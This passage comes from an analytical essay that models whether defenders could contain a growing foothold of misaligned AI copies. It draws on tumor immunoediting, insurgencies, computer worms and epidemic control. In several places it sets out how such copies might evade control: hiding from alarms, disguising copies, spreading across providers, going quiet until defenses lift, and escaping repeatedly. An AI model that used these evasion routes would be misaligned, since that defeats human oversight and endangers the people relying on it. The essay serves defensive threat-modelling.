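| Normal mice | 100% | All grew |
| Mice without lymphocytes | 60% | All grew |

Normal mice rejected 40% of the tumors transplanted from mice without lymphocytes, but none of those from other normal mice. Both kinds grew equally well in mice without lymphocytes, so faster growth doesn't explain the difference. The tumors from normal mice had already developed despite a working immune system.

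Koebel and colleagues (2007) looked for the equilibrium phase by giving normal mice a low dose of the chemical and keeping the ones that showed no growing tumor for months. When they used antibodies to disable parts of the immune system, many of these mice soon developed tumors where the chemical had been injected, so malignant cells had evidently been there all along. Cells from tumors in equilibrium were easy for the immune system to recognize, while cells from tumors that had started growing without the antibodies were not.

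Some evidence about people comes from organ recipients, who take drugs that weaken their immune systems. Engels and colleagues (2011) studied more than 175,000 American transplants and found that recipients developed cancer about twice as often as the general population. The largest increases were in cancers that viruses can cause, including Kaposi's sarcoma, which was about 60 times as common. Breast and prostate cancer were no more common than usual. Failure to control viruses therefore probably explains part of the increase, and the immune system may do much less to prevent some cancers than others.

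### Selecting what the defenders can't see

Immune attack can favor tumor cells that the immune system doesn't recognize, even if it doesn't create them. Suppose a small tumor has a million recognizable cells and a thousand hidden ones. Without immune attack, both populations would grow at 10% a week. If the immune system removes 30% of the recognizable cells each week, their population shrinks at 20% a week while the hidden population keeps growing.

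| Week | Recognizable cells | Hidden cells | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 46 | 100 | 99,000 | 99.9% |
| 69 | 1 | 1 million | almost 100% |

The tumor shrinks to about 19,000 cells over the first 25 weeks, and the immune attack seems to be working. By week 69 the tumor is back to its original size, but the immune system can no longer recognize it. Without the attack, cells hidden from the immune system would have stayed at 0.1% of the tumor, but the tumor would have been about a thousand times larger. Partial control can therefore be much better than none and still leave the defenders with a harder problem.

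Medical treatment can do the same. In *Therapy-induced immunoediting and the evolution of cancer immune escape*, Meng and Wang (2026) describe how a therapy can kill the cells that the immune system recognizes while favoring those that evade it. The surviving cells may remain in equilibrium for a time before growing again. Meng and Wang see this period as a chance to intervene, and they suggest detecting it with repeated tissue samples and blood tests for tumor DNA. They also warn that simply intensifying the immune response has limits.

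*Tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes and tumor-associated macrophages in cancer immunoediting* likewise describes how the immune response against cancer cells pushes them toward resistance. According to *T‐Cell Immunity and Lung Cancer*, current immunotherapies are designed to reactivate the immune system and return an escaping tumor to equilibrium or, ideally, eliminate it.

A majority that removes only the AI copies its alarms detect could get the result in the table. Alarms would become rarer whether the foothold was disappearing or only undetectable copies were left. Defenders could tell which was happening by inspecting computers at random, including those that had triggered no alarm, or by adding a detector that uses a different kind of evidence. For instance, copies that avoid an alarm on suspicious network traffic might still use enough electricity to be noticed on a bill.

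Selection can act only on differences between cells or copies. Tumor cells mutate at random, so a large tumor is likely to contain some that the immune system misses. Copies of an AI model can be identical, so a method that detects one may detect them all. In that case, no part of the foothold would escape detection and survive, unless some copies behaved differently because they were in different places or had changed themselves.

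### A newcomer that can plan

Most plants and animals arrive in a new place in numbers set by chance. A misaligned AI could start 100 copies instead of ten and place them with different cloud providers, which would make it much less likely that bad luck would eliminate them all. Its closest biological equivalent may be an insect that people release to control a weed. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* notes that Williamson and Fitter treated these insects as an exception to the tens rule. The insects established 61% of the time and controlled the weed 32% of the time, partly because people released so many. Planning greatly improved their chances, but more than a third still failed to establish.

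An AI could also adapt without waiting for selection. In the tumor example, hidden cells take 23 weeks to become half the population, but an AI that worked out why defenders had caught one copy could change all the others the same day. The majority can also learn and, unlike resident fish in separate lakes, share what it learns. A software company can send the same fix to every customer, and defenders who understand how one foothold began can close that route to others.

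Some invasive plants, including Brazilian pepper and giant reed, stayed within small areas for decades before they suddenly spread. A foothold might deliberately do the same. If it held steady at 1,000 chips, defenders couldn't tell from its size whether their removals were keeping it there or it had stopped trying to grow.

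## Why do some small insurgencies grow while most are suppressed?

Insurgents are a closer comparison for a misaligned AI than seeds or tumor cells are, because they plan, hide, recruit and learn from failure. An insurgency is an organized armed campaign by a non-state group against a government, which is usually much stronger. Some of the most famous insurgencies, such as the Cuban revolution, began with a few people and ended with the rebels in power. But they are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often small groups fail.

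### The groups that the records miss

In *How Insurgency Begins*, Lewis (2020) looked for every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that collapsed too early to leave much trace, and found 16. Four became viable, meaning they stayed in the country for more than three months with at least 100 troops, according to *Kinship and insurgency* (2020), an account of a talk by Lewis. The other 12 couldn't hold a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the government destroyed them or drove them over the border.

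Most researchers would have missed many of the failures because common datasets omit them. The widely used Correlates of War dataset lists only one Ugandan group from this period, and a more detailed one from Uppsala and Oslo lists seven. If those seven include all four viable groups, anyone relying on them would put the success rate at 57% (4 of 7) instead of 25% (4 of 16). Lewis reviewed 189 journal articles on civil conflict and found that 78% used one of four datasets that leave out the earliest stage of conflict. Datasets can also get dates wrong. The Lord's Resistance Army, the most notorious of the 16 groups, formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates its conflict from 1993.

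Sixteen groups are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If other new rebel groups faced the same odds, four successes in 16 would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 52%.

### Who tells the government?

The Ugandan groups started out small, poor and secret. Even a weak state could destroy such a group once it knew where to look, so Lewis argues that new rebels need silence from civilians more than food, money or recruits. People who live nearby often know who the rebels are and where they were last seen, and a few informants can be enough for the state to destroy a group.

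Suppose 200 villagers know where a group is hiding, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the government. The chance that nobody tells is 13%. If each villager has a 0.1% chance of telling, the chance that nobody tells rises to 82%.

Villagers influence each other's choices, which is central to Lewis's explanation of which groups survive. Villagers can't check how strong or well-meaning a new group is, so they rely on what their relatives say. Where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, family networks spread the same favorable rumors to almost everybody. In mixed areas, these rumors spread less well, and more people are willing to inform on the group. The chapter *Civilians* reports that only groups that formed in ethnically homogeneous areas became viable.

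New rebels therefore have good reason to treat civilians well. They rarely use force against civilians, and they look for small, easy victories over government troops to get people talking. The Lord's Resistance Army at first tried to win villagers over with songs, but it later abducted roughly 25,000 children. Its early behavior poorly predicted what it would do once it was strong, and the same could be true of a misaligned AI that still depended on people's goodwill.

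Douek (2024), in the review *Janet I. Lewis. How Insurgency Begins*, doubts that kinship matters mainly as a channel for rumors, since shared memories and traditions can also tie people to rebels. Lewis's article *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?* does find that ethnic mobilization mattered for the Ugandan groups, but only after they had formed. Douek also objects that Lewis studied only weak states, which are especially prone to rebellion. Lewis thinks strong states have few rebellions because they have good sources of information even in remote areas, and potential rebels expect to be caught.

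A foothold's neighbors would be cloud providers, their customers and other AI agents. Hardly any of the agents in the Hugging Face incident considered alerting a human, so an aligned majority can't assume its own AI systems will report a foothold.

### Cuba and Bolivia

On December 2, 1956, Fidel Castro landed in eastern Cuba with 81 companions, including an Argentine doctor named Che Guevara, to overthrow the dictator Fulgencio Batista. Guevara came to believe that a small, mobile band of fighters could set off a revolution almost anywhere, and in 1966 he entered Bolivia in disguise to start another.

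| | Cuba, 1956–59 | Bolivia, 1966–67 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 82 | About 50 |
| Early losses | All but about 20 dead, captured or scattered within days | Two drowned on a training march, and two deserters told the army about the camp |
| Local recruitment | About 300 fighters in the mountains by mid-1958 | No peasants joined |
| Help from outside the band | Men, money and weapons from supporters in the cities | The Bolivian Communist Party refused to back it |
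| Government response | Announced Castro's death and eased its pursuit | Formed a ranger battalion with American instructors |
| Result | Batista fled on January 1, 1959 | The army captured and killed Guevara in October 1967 |

Guevara's band was more than twice as large as what remained of Castro's after its first few days, so starting size doesn't explain why Castro succeeded and Guevara failed. The bigger difference was recruitment. Castro's band grew about 15-fold in 18 months, doubling every four to five months on average. Some of this growth came from supporters in the city of Santiago, who sent about 50 men in March 1957 alone.

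In Bolivia, the guerrillas had studied Quechua, but people in the area spoke Guaraní. Many peasants had also received land after the 1952 revolution, so they had less reason to rebel. Some told the army what they saw. In August 1967 a farmer guided about ten of the guerrillas to a river crossing where soldiers were waiting.

Castro was lucky as well. A peasant guide betrayed him in early 1957 and planes bombed his camp, but the rebels escaped. Batista's government was also losing support. The United States stopped sending it weapons in March 1958, and its offensive with about 10,000 soldiers failed that summer. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) treats the defection of Cuban officers that year as the tipping point. It concludes that Guevara's theories worked "in the mountains of Cuba but nowhere else".

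Connable and Libicki's list of insurgencies includes Cuba, where Guevara's method famously succeeded, but not Bolivia, where it had its best-known failure. A reader who looked only at the list could therefore overestimate how well the method works.

### A refuge lowers losses

Connable and Libicki compared 89 insurgencies, nearly all of which began after 1945. A conflict generally had to have killed at least 1,000 people to be included. RAND's analysts judged that governments had won 28 and lost 26, that 19 had mixed outcomes, and that 16 were still going on.

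On this list, starting small made almost no difference to who won. Governments won 19 and lost 17 of the conflicts in which the insurgents started small or unorganized, and won nine and lost nine of the others. A small start may still be a handicap, because the list leaves out groups that the government crushed before a thousand people had died, as Connable and Libicki acknowledge. It includes only two of Lewis's 16 Ugandan groups, both among the four that became viable.

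The list is more useful for studying what helps an insurgency that has already grown. One possible factor is a refuge, usually in a neighboring country, where fighters can rest and train without being attacked. Suppose a band recruits 8% of its strength each month and loses 10%, so it shrinks. If its fighters spend half their time in a refuge and losses fall to 5%, it grows by 3% a month and doubles in about two years.

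| Refuge | Government won | Insurgents won | Mixed outcome | Ongoing | Insurgents' share of clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 19% |
| In a country that couldn't keep them out | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| In a country that let them stay | 12 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 63% |

The middle row has only six clear results, so its 50% is weak evidence. Insurgents with a willing host did much better than those with no refuge, but many willing hosts also supplied weapons, money or training. Eight of the 14 insurgencies with an unwilling host had little or no outside support. Connable and Libicki suspect that refuge may be linked to success partly because it is a sign of this wider help. For an AI foothold, a country that merely failed to search its data centers would be much less useful than one that also gave it chips.

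### A patron replaces local income

Rebels with a foreign patron don't have to raise all their money and weapons locally. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents with a state's support won about twice as often as they lost. When the state withdrew its support completely, they lost four times as often as they won.

Angola's civil war shows why steady outside support matters. The rebel group UNITA received help from at least a dozen governments over its lifetime, but none stayed fully committed. China trained its leader, Jonas Savimbi, and a few others, and sent some weapons before Egypt took over as the main sponsor. Most estimates give UNITA only 2,000 to 3,000 fighters by the mid-1970s. Its rival, the MPLA, had the Soviet Union's full backing. In 1975 the Soviets sent tanks and aircraft, and Cuba sent thousands of troops. With this sudden increase in resources, the MPLA kept control of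 the capital.

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) covers 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. Its main analysis uses 59 of them, leaving out one with an unclear outcome and those in which the end of colonial rule or apartheid largely decided the result. Every government that won had substantially reduced the insurgents' "tangible support", meaning recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and refuge. Only two governments that did so still lost.

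Insurgents' material support mattered more to the outcome than their popularity. Governments won 12 of the 14 conflicts in which they cut off the insurgents' supplies but the insurgents remained popular. Governments lost all three conflicts in which they had most people on their side but didn't cut off the supplies. This is encouraging for an aligned majority that can cut off a foothold's servers and bank accounts, even if it can't change the misaligned system's goals.

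The effect of a patron is hard to isolate, however, because several things often change at once. Greek communist rebels lost their refuge and main source of supplies when Yugoslavia closed its border in July 1949, and the army had beaten them by the end of the year. But the rebels had also begun to hold fixed positions, where the army could use its heavier weapons. The army also had a better commander and almost 200,000 troops, roughly double its 1946 size, against about 20,000 rebels. Connable and Libicki think the border closure was essential, but we can't tell from one war what would have happened without it.

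### Does repression create more rebels?

Repression removes some fighters but can also drive their relatives and neighbors to join. It backfires if it adds more fighters than it removes. Suppose a band gains 8% and loses 5% of its members each month, and a crackdown raises its losses to 9%. The band's monthly growth falls from 3% to 1% if anger raises recruitment to 10%, but rises to 4% if anger raises recruitment to 13%.

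Paul and colleagues found that 33 governments combined escalating repression with collective punishment, and 23 of them lost. They also found that governments that concentrated on destroying the insurgents won 32% of the time, compared with 73% for those that gave at least equal attention to the grievances behind the revolt.

A government that is already losing may become more brutal, so these figures don't prove that repression caused the defeats. Ten of the 33 governments won anyway. Connable and Libicki conclude that repression often reduces insurgent violence, at least temporarily. They also found that governments that were democracies in name only won once and lost seven times, partly, they argue, because such governments have to avoid effective repression to keep up appearances. Both studies compare whole wars, so we can't tell from them whether a particular crackdown brought in more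 recruits than it removed.

Violence can also backfire on insurgents. In Peru, the Shining Path guerrillas attacked peasants who resisted them, and more villages formed self-defense groups in response. By 1990 the guerrillas were bogged down fighting the people they claimed to represent. Connable and Libicki found more generally that insurgents who killed civilians indiscriminately tended to lose.

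Copies of an AI have no relatives to anger, so a foothold would probably not gain recruits when its copies are deleted. But a search that shut down the servers of thousands of innocent customers could make them less willing to cooperate with the next search.

### Recovering from a bad start

Governments that begin badly can still win. Governments won 29 of Paul and colleagues' 71 cases, but only nine of those 29 had the upper hand in every phase. Insurgents were ahead in 32 of the 58 earlier phases of the wars governments won. Surviving is also not enough for insurgents to win. The median government victory took eleven years, compared with just under eight for the median government defeat.

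Paul and colleagues made a scorecard of 15 good practices, such as keeping a unified command, and 11 bad ones, such as failing to adapt to new tactics. In all 59 main cases, the government won if it had more good practices than bad in the decisive phase and lost if it had fewer. This perfect record is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had data on nearly 300 factors and already knew who had won. If they had tested 300 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% threshold, about 15 would have seemed to matter by chance. Knowing the outcome can also easily bias judgments such as whether a government was truly committed.

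Even the basic counts are sometimes inconsistent. The 32% and 73% success rates imply 25 government victories in the 59 main cases, but the scorecard table lists 28. Connable and Libicki report on one page that three insurgencies without outside support won, and on the next that only one did. These discrepancies don't overturn the large differences, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

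Governments that defeated an insurgency took a median of almost six years to do so after their good practices first outnumbered their bad ones. They had that long because most insurgencies grow slowly, if at all. An AI foothold that doubled every three months would double 23 times in the same period.

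## What decides the outcome when growth, mobilization and delay are combined?

Governments could take six years to defeat an insurgency because most insurgencies grow slowly. The time an aligned majority has to contain a foothold depends on how fast the foothold grows, how much the majority mobilizes and how late it starts. The model below combines these three factors, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured how fast a misaligned AI would grow or how fast defenders could remove it. Its results depend most on whether it assumes defenders can remove a fixed fraction of the foothold each month or only a fixed number of chips.

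### If removal keeps pace with growth

Suppose a foothold of *N* chips grows at a rate *g*, and defenders remove a fraction *r* of it each month. Its size then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = (*g* − *r*) × *N*.

The foothold shrinks if its removal rate, *r*, is higher than its growth rate, *g*, and grows if *r* is lower, whatever its size. For example, if it starts with 1,000 chips and doubles every two months, *g* is about 35% a month, so a removal rate of 50% a month makes it shrink by about 15% a month.

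A late start doesn't change who wins. If defenders begin after six months, the foothold has 8,000 chips and they need 14 months to cut it back to 1,000. If they begin after a year, it has 64,000 and they need 27 months. The foothold can do far more harm in the second case.

### If removal has a limit

Now suppose defenders can remove at most *K* chips a month, so that

d*N*/d*t* = *g* × *N* − *K*.

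The foothold shrinks only while it has fewer than *K*/*g* chips. (The tipping point of 5,000 chips in the earlier example is 500 divided by 10%.) If it starts with *N*₀ chips and nobody acts, it reaches the tipping point after

*L* = (1/*g*) × ln(*K*/(*g* × *N*₀))

months. This is the containment deadline, the longest response delay that still lets defenders win with that capacity.

Suppose the majority has 20 million chips and uses 1% of them for defense, and each defending chip lets defenders remove 0.05 foothold chips a month. *K* is then 10,000 chips a month. A foothold that starts with 1,000 chips and doubles every two months passes the tipping point, about 28,900 chips, after 9.7 months. The table gives the deadline in months for other cases.

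| Foothold's doubling time | 0.1% mobilized | 1% mobilized | 10% mobilized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10.1 | 23.4 | 36.7 |
| 2 months | 3.1 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

Small differences in timing matter a great deal near the deadline. Defenders who start a month before it face 20,400 chips and eliminate the foothold in about three and a half months. If they start a month after it, they face 40,800 chips, and a year later the foothold has about 790,000.

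Growth matters more than mobilization because *K* appears only inside the logarithm, so each tenfold increase in mobilization adds only 6.6 months to the 9.7-month deadline. The growth rate divides the whole expression, so faster growth shortens the whole wait. If the foothold doubled every month instead of every two, the majority would have to mobilize 58% of its chips to restore the original deadline, compared with the 42% of output that the United States mobilized at its peak in the Second World War.

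The logarithm also makes the deadline less sensitive to the model's least certain input, the 0.05 chips removed per defending chip. That figure is a guess, but if it is ten times too high, the deadline moves by only 6.6 months.

Two simplifications make the deadline too short: the majority's chips don't grow, and the foothold never runs out of room. If the majority's chips grew 2.6-fold a year and defenders always used 1% of them, the deadline would be 13.6 months. Under the logistic curve described earlier, the foothold adds the most chips per month at half its ceiling, when it adds *g*/4 times the ceiling. If the ceiling were below about 115,000 chips, that would be less than 10,000 chips a month, and defenders would eventually win however late they started. Securing the computers that a foothold could take next lowers the ceiling, so it can remove the deadline.

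### What computer worms showed

Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, offer a test of how reaction time and growth combine. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002). It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the company had fixed more than three weeks earlier.

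Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated how quickly defenders would have had to react to contain a worm like Code Red. They counted the worm as contained if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, it had infected no more than 1% of 360,000 vulnerable computers after 24 hours. They first assumed that every computer on the internet took part in the defense.

In the simulation, defenders who blocked infected computers one at a time had to block each within 20 minutes to contain the worm. The worm tried ten random addresses a second, and about one in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer, so an infected machine needed about 20 minutes to reach a vulnerable computer. A machine blocked sooner infected fewer than one other on average. With any longer delay, the worm would eventually have infected every vulnerable computer.

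If defenders instead shared a filter that recognized the worm's code, they had two hours to get it ready. The worm spread freely until the filter was ready and then stopped, because the filter used what defenders had learned from the first infection to protect everyone.

These two results qualify the rule that delay affects only the damage. The rule holds for a single delay before defenders start, as with the filter. But a delay that recurs with every infected machine lowers the removal rate and can decide the outcome.

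Defenders had less time to respond to faster worms, roughly in inverse proportion to the worm's speed. To limit infections to 10%, defenders with a shared filter had 18 minutes against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, and 2 minutes against one that tried 1,000. By this arithmetic, the simulated Code Red doubled every 14 minutes. The real one was slower, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put its doubling time at 37 minutes.

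The Slammer worm of January 2003 initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same team's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). It infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 computers in all. Many sites began to filter its traffic within an hour, which is long enough for more than 400 doublings at the initial rate. The filters were easy to apply and accurate because few legitimate programs used the same channel, but they did nothing to limit the spread because Slammer had already infected almost every computer it could.

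An AI foothold would probably grow much more slowly outside a data center than the Slammer worm did. Slammer fit in a 404-byte packet, while the smaller models in the replication tests take up over 100 gigabytes and need scarce hardware. Inside one company, though, the number of agents on OpenAI's message board at first doubled every 31 minutes, slightly faster than the Code Red worm.

Repair was far slower than filtering. In the last week of July 2001, the number of computers with Microsoft's fix rose by an average of 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and a prediction that Code Red would return on August 1. It did, and infected about 275,000 computers that day. The share of patched machines rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. Restarting a computer removed the worm but left the flaw, so many machines could be infected again.

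### A few gaps can be enough

Real defenders can't filter every connection. *Internet Quarantine* simulated the spread of the Code Red worm under partial filtering. When 75% of customer networks had filters at their edges, switched on within two hours, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable computers in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because those providers also carry other networks' traffic.

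Even the 100 best-connected providers couldn't keep infections below 18% against a worm ten times as fast, however quickly they reacted. Their filters missed 0.3% of the paths between networks, or 1.1% of those between individual computers. If such gaps were spread evenly, infections would still double about every two hours through them.

Defense against an AI foothold may resemble defense by customer networks more than defense by large providers, because although five companies own most AI chips, each can switch off only its own. If Google removes every rogue copy from its servers, copies elsewhere can still spread.

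### Spreading before anyone notices

Epidemiologists have a precise condition for when removals come too late. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when health authorities can end an outbreak by isolating people with symptoms. They combined the basic reproduction number *R*₀, which is the average number of people each case infects before anyone is immune or intervenes, with θ, the fraction of infections that come from people without symptoms, including those who never develop any.

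If authorities isolate everyone perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each case still infects *R*₀ × θ others. The outbreak ends only if that number is below one. If isolation prevents just a fraction ε of the later infections, each case infects

*R*₀ × (1 − ε × (1 − θ))

others.

Fraser and colleagues estimated an *R*₀ of 2 to 4 for the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, with θ below 11%. Perfect isolation would have left each case infecting at most 0.44 others. With an *R*₀ of 3 and a θ of 10%, isolation that was 75% effective would have been just enough to contain the outbreak, with each case infecting 0.98 others. For pandemic influenza, they put θ between 30% and 50%. With an *R*₀ of 3 and a θ of 40%, each case would infect 1.2 others even under perfect isolation, and the outbreak would keep growing unless authorities also traced contacts or restricted movement.

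For AI, θ would be the fraction of its new copies that a copy sets up before defenders recognize it. If each copy would otherwise set up five others, defenders would have to catch the average copy before it had set up one. Any delay between recognizing a copy and shutting it down increases θ, just as SARS patients in Hong Kong infected more people when they were slow to reach a hospital.

Containment can also fail because capacity is limited. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) modeled Covid-19 in a country like Germany and found two tipping points. Control failed if people who didn't know they were infected each infected more than about two others, or if cases outgrew the number that health workers could trace. In one simulation, each undetected case infected slightly too many others, so cases rose slowly for about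 100 days and then shot up once they exceeded the tracing limit.

A small increase in how readily something spreads can also cause a large jump in the final damage. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* models an epidemic that infects almost nobody when *R*₀ is 2.3, but overwhelms the testing system and infects about half the population when *R*₀ is 2.7. Officials would see little difference between the two scenarios in the early case counts.

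### When new footholds keep appearing

So far there has been one foothold, but a misaligned model could escape repeatedly. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows that unauthorized copies can accumulate even if every line of them dies out. Let *H* be the number of authorized copies and *U* the number of unauthorized ones. In each generation,

*H* becomes *a* × *H*, and *U* becomes *b* × *U* + *c* × *H*.

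Here *a* is the growth of the authorized population, *b* is the average number of unauthorized successors that each unauthorized copy leaves, and *c* is the number that each authorized copy produces. If *b* is below one, unauthorized copies die out on their own. But if *a* is above one, the authorized population produces more of them each time. Starting from no unauthorized copies, their number after *t* generations is

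*U* = *H*₀ × *c* × (*a*^*t* − *b*^*t*)/(*a* − *b*).

Suppose a company starts with a million authorized copies and increases them by 10% a month. Each month, one in 10,000 of these copies sets up an unauthorized copy, and each unauthorized copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors.

| Years | Authorized copies | Unauthorized copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| 1 | 3.1 million | 520 |
| 3 | 31 million | 5,200 |
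| 5 | 304 million | 51,000 |

The unauthorized copies settle at about one in 6,000, so this process alone never lets them overtake the majority, but their number could still exceed a fixed removal capacity. Defenders would find it hard to fix the problem by removing copies faster. Even if they removed every unauthorized copy before it left a successor, the total would fall by only 45%, because new ones would keep escaping. Cutting the number of escapes by 90% would reduce the total by 90%.

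A steady inflow also brings the containment deadline forward. If *F* chips' worth of new copies arrive each month, the deadline becomes

*L* = (1/*g*) × ln(*K*/(*g* × *N*₀ + *F*)).

An inflow of 1,000 chips a month cuts the original 9.7 months to 5.8. If the inflow is larger than *K*, defenders can't shrink a foothold of any size.

Preventing escapes is especially valuable when defenders are close to their limit. Malmberg and Britton (2020), in *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective*, simulated 100 tracing teams that each needed two days per case, enough to handle 50 new cases a day. When 80 infected travelers arrived each day, an epidemic was almost certain. Cutting arrivals to 20 almost eliminated the risk. With unlimited tracing capacity, cutting arrivals hardly mattered, because effective tracing prevented an epidemic anyway and imperfect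 tracing only postponed it.

Cadotte also proves that defenders can lose by alternating between two methods that would each work alone. Suppose a foothold uses two cloud providers, and defenders can clear only one each month. Each copy at the other provider then moves to the one just cleared and becomes two copies. If defenders clear the same provider twice in a row, they remove every copy. If they switch providers every month, they keep clearing the empty one, and the foothold doubles each month.

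### Which kind of removal fits AI?

Some defenses can act against many copies of an AI at once. A cloud provider can write one rule that closes every account with a certain pattern of activity, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Such rules and software fixes sent to every customer resemble the shared filter against Code Red, and they work best if the copies are alike. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm disguised every copy differently, a filter would be no better than blocking computers one at a time. An AI that can rewrite its own tools might disguise its copies this way.

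Investigations and seizures don't scale this way, because somebody has to work out who controls a front company, persuade a judge and send people to a building. Twice as many front companies need about twice as many investigators, who take time to train. AI could do much of the analysis, but probably couldn't replace the judge or the visit.

*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in public health. Tracing and isolation may work while cases are few, then fail when there are too many to trace. The effectiveness of masks and limits on gatherings depends less on the size of the outbreak, but these measures burden everyone. The AI equivalent would be to cut off all unverified customers, most of whom are innocent.

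Models of AI populations have mostly left out limits on containment capacity. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a constant fraction of copies disappears each round. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models how misbehavior spreads between agents' working sessions, gives each session a fixed rate of correction, quarantine or reset. Both models can show whether an AI population would grow, but neither gives a deadline for containing it.

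A realistic defense would combine the two kinds of removal. If automatic systems remove 25% of the foothold each month from the start, its net growth falls from 35% to about 10% a month. Investigators who can remove another 10,000 chips a month then have four years to start instead of 9.7 months. Automatic defenses that can't contain the foothold alone can therefore still give slow institutions enough time to act.

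This benefit disappears where no automatic system reaches. Air and colleagues warn that once an agent replicates beyond the computers it started on, there is "no single off switch". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a proposal by Vermeer (2025) for an AI that hunts rogue AI wherever it spreads. It could multiply with its target, so the majority could remove something closer to a fixed share of the rogue copies in each period, rather than a fixed number. But the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target to work, so the majority would be releasing a second AI that it might not control.

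### Jumps and hidden copies

The effect of a resource jump depends on whether defenders remove a fixed share of the foothold or a fixed number of chips each month. If they remove 50% of the foothold a month, a tenfold jump adds 15 months to the cleanup but doesn't change the result, provided the foothold doesn't also disable the defenses. If they can remove only 10,000 chips a month, the same jump brings the deadline forward by 6.6 months. A jump from 1,000 chips to 29,000 would use up all the time before the deadline at once.

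Spare capacity protects against a sudden jump. Contreras and colleagues simulated the arrival of 4,000 undetected Covid-19 cases, most of them within a week. A health system that could trace contacts for 718 new cases a day absorbed them, while one that could handle 470 lost control. Even the larger system failed when about 3,300 cases arrived every six weeks, because it hadn't recovered from the first wave before the second came. A defense that copes with ordinary growth may therefore be too small for a jump, or for two jumps close together.

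Hidden copies can keep multiplying however fast defenders remove the others. Suppose one new copy in five ends up where defenders never look. Even if defenders removed all the others instantly, the hidden copies would set up more hidden copies at a fifth of the original rate, or 7% a month, and double every ten months. Defenders could contain them only if the hidden copies lost their computers for other reasons at more than 7% a month. Copies that defenders miss in one search are a smaller problem, because the defenders may find them in the next.

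If removal capacity is fixed, hidden copies also make defenders think the deadline is later than it is. Defenders who can see only half of the foothold overestimate their remaining time by one doubling time, which is two months in the example. If they clear 99% of a 20,000-chip foothold and then stop looking, the remaining 200 chips grow to the tipping point in a little over 14 months.

Defenders may not be able to tell when it is safe to stop. The researchers who studied the Slammer worm pointed out that a worm could infect its targets and then go quiet, leaving many infected machines undiscovered. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* raises the same problem for emergency measures such as disconnecting networks. A surviving AI would probably stay hidden while the networks were down, and people who saw no sign of it would want to reconnect them. The only sure remedy the paper offers is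 to leave some or all of those measures in place indefinitely, at extreme cost.
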